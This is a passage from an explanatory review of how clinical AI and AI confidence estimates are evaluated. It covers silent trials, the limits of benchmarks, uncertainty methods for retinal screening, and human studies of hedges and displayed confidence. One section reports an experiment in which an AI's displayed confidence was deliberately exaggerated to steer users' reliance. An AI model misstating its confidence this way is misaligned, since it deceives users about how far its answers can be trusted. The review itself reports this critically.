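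Such a complete collapse is unusual. *DEPLOYR* describes a silent trial of 12 models that predict laboratory results, in which AUROC was generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One suspected cause was that the live system did not have some of the data found in the hospital's archive when it made predictions. A more recent system of AI agents searches clinical notes for immune-related side effects of treatment. It also did somewhat worse on 884 notes in a silent trial than on older ones, according to *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that hospitals run silent trials in very different ways and lack clear guidelines for them.

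A silent trial would also remove the suspicion that an alarm makes its own predictions count as correct, because clinicians wouldn't see the alarm and so couldn't order antibiotics in response. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. However, researchers can't measure alarm fatigue or any benefit to patients in a silent trial.

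Measuring the effect of the alerts requires a controlled trial that randomizes whether clinicians see them. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) similarly defines a system's utility as the change in what people can achieve because they used it. The paper cites the Epic model as a failure that alerted incorrectly on 18% of patients, but that figure includes correct alerts, and the false alerts come to 16%.

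The Epic model had a more favourable result in a randomized trial that Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran in an emergency department, where alerts went to both the treating clinicians and pharmacists. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that septic patients received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when clinicians received alerts. This result is compatible with the Michigan study. Sepsis models tend to work better on patients who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it on a ward, and a pharmacist who prepares the drugs early can save time even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. But the trial shows that a poor AUROC at one hospital doesn't establish whether an alarm is useful at another.

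Trials of this kind are rare. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a review of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three devices for clinical effectiveness.

Patients, equipment and clinical habits change after launch, so a hospital has to keep measuring the alarm's performance. *Evidence sufficiency assessment* recommends tracking errors among the cases that the AI handles without review and, if errors rise, recalibrating it or sending every case to a doctor. An effective alarm makes errors harder to track because if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis, and the record will show a false alarm. A hospital can reduce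 this problem by having doctors review a random sample of records, including those of patients who never triggered an alert. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for monitoring but little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### How far clinical benchmarks go

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues conclude from such failures that hospitals should use benchmarks only to find candidate models, never to justify deployment. Their 2026 ICML paper, *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, calls for more prospective studies and for policies that reward them. Another version of the abstract makes the milder claim that benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness.

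No set of stored records can show whether nurses will respond to an alert or whether patients will live longer, which are the effects that matter most on a ward. Stored records can still provide good evidence against a model, as they did at Michigan. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) treats good benchmark performance as necessary but not sufficient, and attributes the gap between benchmark and real-world performance to unstated assumptions, such as that a convenient outcome resembles the real one. However, Zhang and colleagues note that some models with modest benchmark results have helped patients, and the emergency department trial is one example. A hospital that rejected every model with a mediocre score would have missed that benefit.

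Their paper sets out which evidence hospitals should ask for, but its proposals don't bring any particular model closer to use. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026) provide a more concrete contribution, a benchmark of uncertainty methods for eye screening. It extends the early retinopathy benchmark to three diseases, with more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 public datasets. They compared six uncertainty methods on three versions of an image classifier, and no method was best throughout.

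One of their measures, close to what a clinic would want to know, is the largest share of images that the software can classify by itself with at most 5% of those classifications wrong. With a general-purpose image model, the simple softmax baseline reached 43.7% for glaucoma. Averaging predictions over 20 altered copies of each image raised this to 60.8%, and raised the share for age-related macular degeneration from 4.7% to 57.3%. For diabetic retinopathy, no method exceeded 6.0% on any of the three classifiers, so a clinic with this error limit would have to send nearly every image to a specialist.

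Methods that worked on everyday photographs did not always work here. A form of focal loss raised calibration error for all three diseases (from 0.045 to 0.165 for diabetic retinopathy, for example), although focal loss had reduced it on CIFAR-10 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Disagreement within an ensemble predicted errors less well than the softmax baseline in all nine combinations of disease and classifier. That result may not apply to ordinary deep ensembles, because Jebeli and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network separately, and sharing all the other layers limits how much the networks can disagree.

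Conformal prediction gave the most consistent results. Here it produces a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and the observed share, called coverage, ranged from 86% to 95%. But there are only two labels, so a set containing both "healthy" and "diseased" is always right and gives no information about the patient. Jebeli and colleagues did not systematically measure how often the sets contained both labels, and they acknowledge that good coverage doesn't establish clinical usefulness.

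The 5% error limit has a similar weakness, because a missed disease and an unnecessary referral count equally. If 50 of 1,000 people have the disease, software that calls everyone healthy meets the limit without referring any images, yet it misses all 50 and has zero net benefit. The benchmark would be more useful for deployment if it also reported net benefit at a few values of p.

A clinic can use these results to choose two or three methods for its own disease and classifier, which is the role Zhang and colleagues would allow a benchmark. It can't yet treat them as external validation, because Jebeli and colleagues fitted conformal prediction on a random fifth of the test images, which came from the same sources as the images used for scoring. Their confidence intervals also don't account for variation across new clinics or repeated training runs. A clinic with a different camera would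 need to recalibrate on its own images and run the system silently, as the Toronto team did, before anyone acts on the system's referrals.

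## Whether confidence estimates help people decide

A confidence estimate, such as a percentage next to a chatbot's answer, is helpful only if people act on it sensibly. Devic and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure human uplift, which means testing whether people who receive advice with a confidence estimate decide better than people who receive the same advice without one, and better than people who receive no advice. The first comparison shows whether the estimate adds anything to the advice, and the second shows whether people would be better off without the AI.

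*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people answered questions from the US law-school admission test 10% more accurately with a language model's help. But when the researchers made the model right half the time, the people who used it did 4% worse than the model alone.

People can over-rely on an AI by accepting its answer when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting its answer when it is right. A good confidence estimate should reduce both errors, but a change that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious reduces one and increases the other.

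Devic and colleagues argue that research on uncertainty methods has lost sight of the aim of helping users, since few papers include human participants. Wang and colleagues observe that researchers mostly judge these methods by ECE and similar scores rather than by the decisions that follow.

### Exaggerated confidence and better decisions

The best-known evidence against relying on calibration comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022). Participants did four tasks: naming a painting's period, recognizing a US city from a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, and guessing a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker.

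The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people. It was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, while participants on their own were right 64% to 73% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, so it was roughly calibrated.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected data from 246 people, who moved their marker after only about half the advice. They trained a small neural network to predict when people would respond to advice and by how much. They then used it to find the version of the AI's confidence that should lead to the most accurate final answers:

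displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(α·|A| + β))

A is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence, and α and β are the two numbers to fit. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and the lowest confidence shown is 73%. The fitted β was large, so even low-confidence advice was shown with fairly high confidence.

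In the main experiment, 50 new participants per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence. The exaggerated confidence improved accuracy more on nearly all the tasks. In a UK repeat with 50 people per task, the advantage of exaggeration was 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. With the US and UK data combined, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.009.

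Stronger confidence from an AI can improve a person's decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and worsen them when it is less accurate. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 85, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 36 questions, and the AI is right on about 71% of those. If the person switches to the AI's answer in half the disagreements, regardless of who is right, their final accuracy is 77.5%. If stronger confidence persuades them to switch in three quarters of the disagreements, their accuracy rises to 81%. But if the AI is right on only 60 questions, switching in three quarters of the disagreements instead of half lowers their accuracy from 65% to 62.5%.

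The exaggeration thus corrected people's under-reliance on an adviser that was better than they were. It may also have offset an error in the instructions, which said the advice was about 80% accurate on every task. On the paintings, where the UK gain was largest, it was 90% accurate. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover how good the advice was or to notice the exaggeration.

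### Calibrated confidence that misleads a sensible user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, identified a different problem, which can arise even when people respond sensibly to confidence estimates. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as either the AI's confidence or their own rises, and they call this behaviour monotone.

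Suppose a doctor and an AI assess 200 patients. The doctor examines each patient, while the AI uses only the laboratory results. The table shows how many patients in each group are ill.

| | AI's confidence in illness: 20% | AI's confidence in illness: 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's suspicion is low | 4 of 80 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Doctor's suspicion is high | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |

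The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 20 of the 100 patients in the first column are ill and 40 of the 100 in the second. The doctor's judgment is also informative. But when the laboratory results look harmless, the doctor becomes suspicious only after finding something striking in the examination, so high suspicion is stronger evidence of illness in the first column than in the second.

If a missed illness and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the doctor should treat only the 20 patients in the lower left cell. This leads to 48 mistakes: 44 missed illnesses and 4 unnecessary treatments. But it means treating suspicious cases when the AI's confidence is 20% and not when it is 40%, which no monotone decision maker would do. The best monotone policy, treating everyone with high suspicion, leads to 56 mistakes.

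Human-alignment is the condition that rules this out. If neither the AI's confidence nor the person's is lower in one group of cases than in another, the true probability must not be lower either. In symbols, with a for the AI's confidence and h for the human's:

if a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′, then P(ill | a, h) ≤ P(ill | a′, h′)

The largest violation, called the maximum alignment error, is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35 here. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that if the condition holds exactly, some monotone policy is as good as the best possible one. Small violations do limited harm. For example, if a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, an alignment error of 0.02 lowers the score by at most 0.05 points per decision.

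Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many cases in which a calibrated model is suboptimal for people who combine the AI's predictions with their own, but in other cases a calibrated AI is also aligned. Devic and colleagues overstate the theorem when they describe it as proof that calibrated models are always suboptimal for these people.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence. The doctor would first enter a level of suspicion. For a suspicious case, the software would then display 80% instead of 20%, or 45% instead of 40%, and a doctor who treats above 50% would make the right choice. The displayed numbers would still be calibrated, unlike the exaggerated ones in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment. But users would have to enter their opinion before seeing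 the software's estimate, and the calibration requires enough past cases at each level of confidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The AI's confidence was almost perfectly aligned for the city photographs, the only task on which people with advice had a higher AUROC than the advice alone. For paintings, AUROC was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with advice, and 0.87 for the advice alone. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also urge caution.

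### A card game with adjustable alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested the idea more directly in a later experiment with 703 participants, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants played a game in which a computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card, saw the AI's probability that it was red, and could then revise their guess. They played 24 rounds and earned a bonus of 12 pence for each point won.

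The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers changed the alignment by biasing which 21 cards the participants saw. About 100 people played in each of four groups, and another 302 supplied data for recalibrating the AI in the last group.

| Cards the participants saw | Maximum alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | 0.10 | 0.090 |
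| Biased towards the AI's probability | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Same bias towards it, AI realigned | 0.12 | 0.033 |

When participants' first guess was not the best one, the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than the third group. The third group had the lowest ECE, so anyone choosing among the three by ECE would have picked the group that made the worst decisions. Given the AI's design, the differences in ECE are probably noise, in which case calibration could not have predicted which group would do best.

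The 15-point gap can't be attributed to alignment alone, because the groups also differed in what the participants knew. In the third group, the cards tended to mislead people in the same direction as the AI, so the AI was more likely to agree with a wrong first guess. The theory doesn't fully explain the gap either, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated that the best monotone policy was barely worse in the third group than in the others.

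The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because their cards came from the same biased process and only the AI's numbers differed. Realignment raised the share of best guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong in rounds where the first guess was already the best one and weak in the others. The researchers expect a larger effect with more data and finer adjustments, but the benefit shown so far is small.

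### From a model's confidence to a user's

Most people who use a language model see no confidence percentage and have to judge from the text whether an answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much information is lost this way. In its experiments, 301 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance.

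Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.57 when the text contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", and 0.54 when it contained a long explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues then examined what happens when the wording matches the model's confidence. They had shown the same questions with phrases of low, medium and high confidence, so they could select the cases in which the phrase matched. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

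Yet participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to outperform the model. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. Recognizing a doubtful answer helps only if the person can do something about it. An employee who checks a support assistant's drafts can open the help page, so the same improvement in judgment might help much more there.

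The choice of phrase also affects how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 0% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The last two differ by 32 percentage points, though a developer might treat them as synonyms.

### Hedges that carried no information

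Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges lead to better decisions. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them use any source they liked. Some participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were right on four questions and wrong on four. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, so a hedge did not indicate that an answer was wrong.

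The table gives the percentage of right final answers, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Group | All questions | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2 | 77.9 | 64.7 |
| AI without hedges | 63.9 | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9 | 88.7 | 40.1 |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8 | 90.2 | 47.8 |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points compared with the AI without hedges, mainly by reducing over-reliance. Impersonal hedges had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People without the AI still did best in this table, probably because they looked things up. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group that saw the AI without hedges.

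Extra trust helped participants in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study because the adviser was better than they were, while extra suspicion helped in Kim and colleagues' study because the AI was right only half the time. Neither improvement required a better ranking of right and wrong answers.

The figures also give a rough idea of how accurate an AI must be before it helps people. If participants kept responding as they did here, they would do as well with the plain AI as with no AI once it was right about 75% of the time. For the AI with first-person hedges, the break-even accuracy would be about 58%. People would probably respond differently to a more accurate AI, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

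Informative hedges might have helped only a little. In the group with first-person hedges, participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong was 52.0% if it hedged and 43.6% if it didn't. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 89.2% with a hedge and 92.9% without one. If the AI had hedged on all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, average accuracy would have been about 72.5%, only three points higher than with random hedges. An uncertainty method could improve from an AUROC of 0.5 to a perfect 1 and barely change people's decisions, because they often ignore the hedge. With more practice, users might learn that the hedges are reliable and take them more seriously.

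### Highlighting the doubtful parts

In longer outputs, a display can highlight particular words. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers to correct code written by an AI. The programmers worked without highlights, with highlights on the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, or with highlights on the tokens a programmer would most likely need to edit.

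Highlighting low-probability tokens helped programmers no more than highlighting nothing. A model may give a function's name a low probability because many other names would work equally well. In one example, the highlight fell on a harmless function name, while the mistake was a "1" that should have been "−1". Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited drew attention to mistakes like this one, and programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes.

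That result shows how useful good highlights could be, but it doesn't show that an existing method can produce them. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated the likelihood of an edit by having nine other programmers correct the same code. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model, found that the level of detail at which uncertainty is shown also matters. Marking uncertain tokens made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Showing uncertainty about the relations in an answer made them click on links or search the web less often. Some people seem to have used the display instead of checking the answer, which defeats the display's purpose if the estimates are poor.

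The best way to display an AI's confidence can also depend on whether people will later have to work without the AI. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested three ways of presenting the same AI's confidence. Novices practised estimating probabilities with help from the AI, which was about 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. The study concluded that the display that is best for the model's calibration is not necessarily best for human learning.

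### Whether ECE, the Brier score or AUROC predicts better decisions

Nobody has yet shown that a better score on any of these metrics reliably leads to better human decisions. The experiments above show that the link can fail. When Vodrahalli and colleagues made calibration worse, decisions improved. Steyvers and colleagues found that the calibration and AUROC of users' own estimates improved, but accuracy did not. None of the experiments tested whether the Brier score predicts better decisions.

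Other studies are more encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites work by Marusich and colleagues (2024), in which people made better decisions when shown a classifier's predictions and uncertainty than when shown its predictions alone. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which displaying an AI's numerical confidence improved performance. Confidence estimates can therefore help people, but it is unknown whether the method with the better benchmark score helps them more.

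Answering that would require testing many uncertainty methods on the same task, with both the usual metrics and human participants. Devic and colleagues call for studies of this kind. With only eight methods, the correlation between a metric and the gain in human accuracy would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, even before allowing for noise in the human results.

Researchers in language technology have done such checks before. ROUGE's creator found that its scores correlated with people's judgments of summaries, which gave others a reason to optimise for ROUGE. Callison-Burch and colleagues reported in 2006 that BLEU scores sometimes correlated poorly with human judgments of translations, and researchers went on to develop new metrics. Devic and colleagues warn that without similar evidence for calibration metrics, the field risks "flying blind". ROUGE's later failures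 in grading short answers show that such a check holds only for the task researchers tested.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) takes a more favourable view of calibration and argues that it should become a primary target for evaluating and training models. But it also criticizes current evaluations for staying close to ECE, especially for agents that must decide whether to act, gather evidence or ask for help. The two positions can be reconciled because calibration directly affects software that compares a probability with a threshold, while a person may ignore the number, misread it, or already know what it is based on.

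### Cost, narrow results and misleading numbers

Human studies cost more than another run on TriviaQA, but not always much more. Vodrahalli and colleagues spent about 1,350 dollars on participants for their first data collection and main experiment. Kim and colleagues paid 5 dollars for each of 656 complete responses, or about 3,300 dollars before platform fees. Data quality is the harder problem. Kim and colleagues had to exclude 38% of those responses under rules they had set in advance.

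The results may also apply only to one interface, one group of users and one level of AI accuracy. A percentage that helps crowdworkers judge paintings may not help a doctor who has used the same software for a year. Microsoft's *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, a design guide based on the study of programmers, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their system's users. This dependence on context limits how far one experiment can generalize. Benchmark scores have the same limitation, and they don't measure decisions.

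Tuning an AI's stated confidence to users' biases raises a more serious objection. If people give too little weight to an AI's advice, exaggerating its confidence may help them now. But a user who learns that "95%" means 80% may start to discount every figure, and a program that uses the same figure will set the wrong threshold. The benefit also depends on the AI's accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in simulations that exaggeration added 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate but only 0.7 points at 75%. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use.

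Developers can improve how an AI communicates uncertainty without misstating its confidence. They can report its accuracy correctly, choose clearer phrases, highlight more relevant words, or calibrate separately for users with different levels of confidence. But even honest hedging can make people less inclined to use an AI. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study rated their desire to use the AI at 2.91 on a five-point scale when it hedged in the first person, compared with 3.25 when it didn't hedge.

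### A small study for a new uncertainty method

A research group with a new method could test it on a task like the support company's. Each participant would review 40 draft answers and decide whether to send each one or check it against the help pages. The drafts should contain errors at the assistant's actual rate, because an unrealistic rate can make exaggerated confidence or extra caution look good.

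Random assignment would create four groups:

| Group | What the participants get | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question and the help pages | Whether the AI helps at all |
| 2 | The AI's draft as well | The effect of advice alone |
| 3 | The draft with the new method's confidence | The effect of the new method |
| 4 | The draft with the same confidence figures in shuffled order | The effect of seeing any figures |

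Participants in the first group would write or choose their own answers. The fourth group matters because random hedges improved accuracy in Kim and colleagues' study. If the third and fourth groups do equally well, the new method's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones has not helped the participants.

The main result should reflect the cost of people's decisions. Suppose eight of the 40 drafts are wrong, and the support company's usual costs apply (1 euro per check, 3 per uncaught mistake). Checking ten drafts and catching three errors costs the company 25 euros, slightly more than the 24 euros for sending everything unchecked, while catching six errors with the same ten checks brings the cost down to 16. The researchers should also report results separately for right and wrong drafts, to show over-reliance and under-reliance, and record how long people took.

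The number of participants the study needs depends on the size of the effect. If individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 63 people per group, or 252 across the four groups, give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. If quality checks exclude as many people as in Kim and colleagues' study, the researchers would have to recruit about 410, which would cost about $2,050 at $5 each. Detecting a difference of 2 points, the size of the gain from realignment in the card game, would take about 390 people per group.

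Before collecting data, the group should register its main comparison, its exclusion rules and the exact display. Afterwards it should publish the new method's ECE, Brier score and AUROC on the same 40 drafts alongside the human results. One study can't establish which metric predicts better decisions, but other researchers could combine it with later studies to find out.
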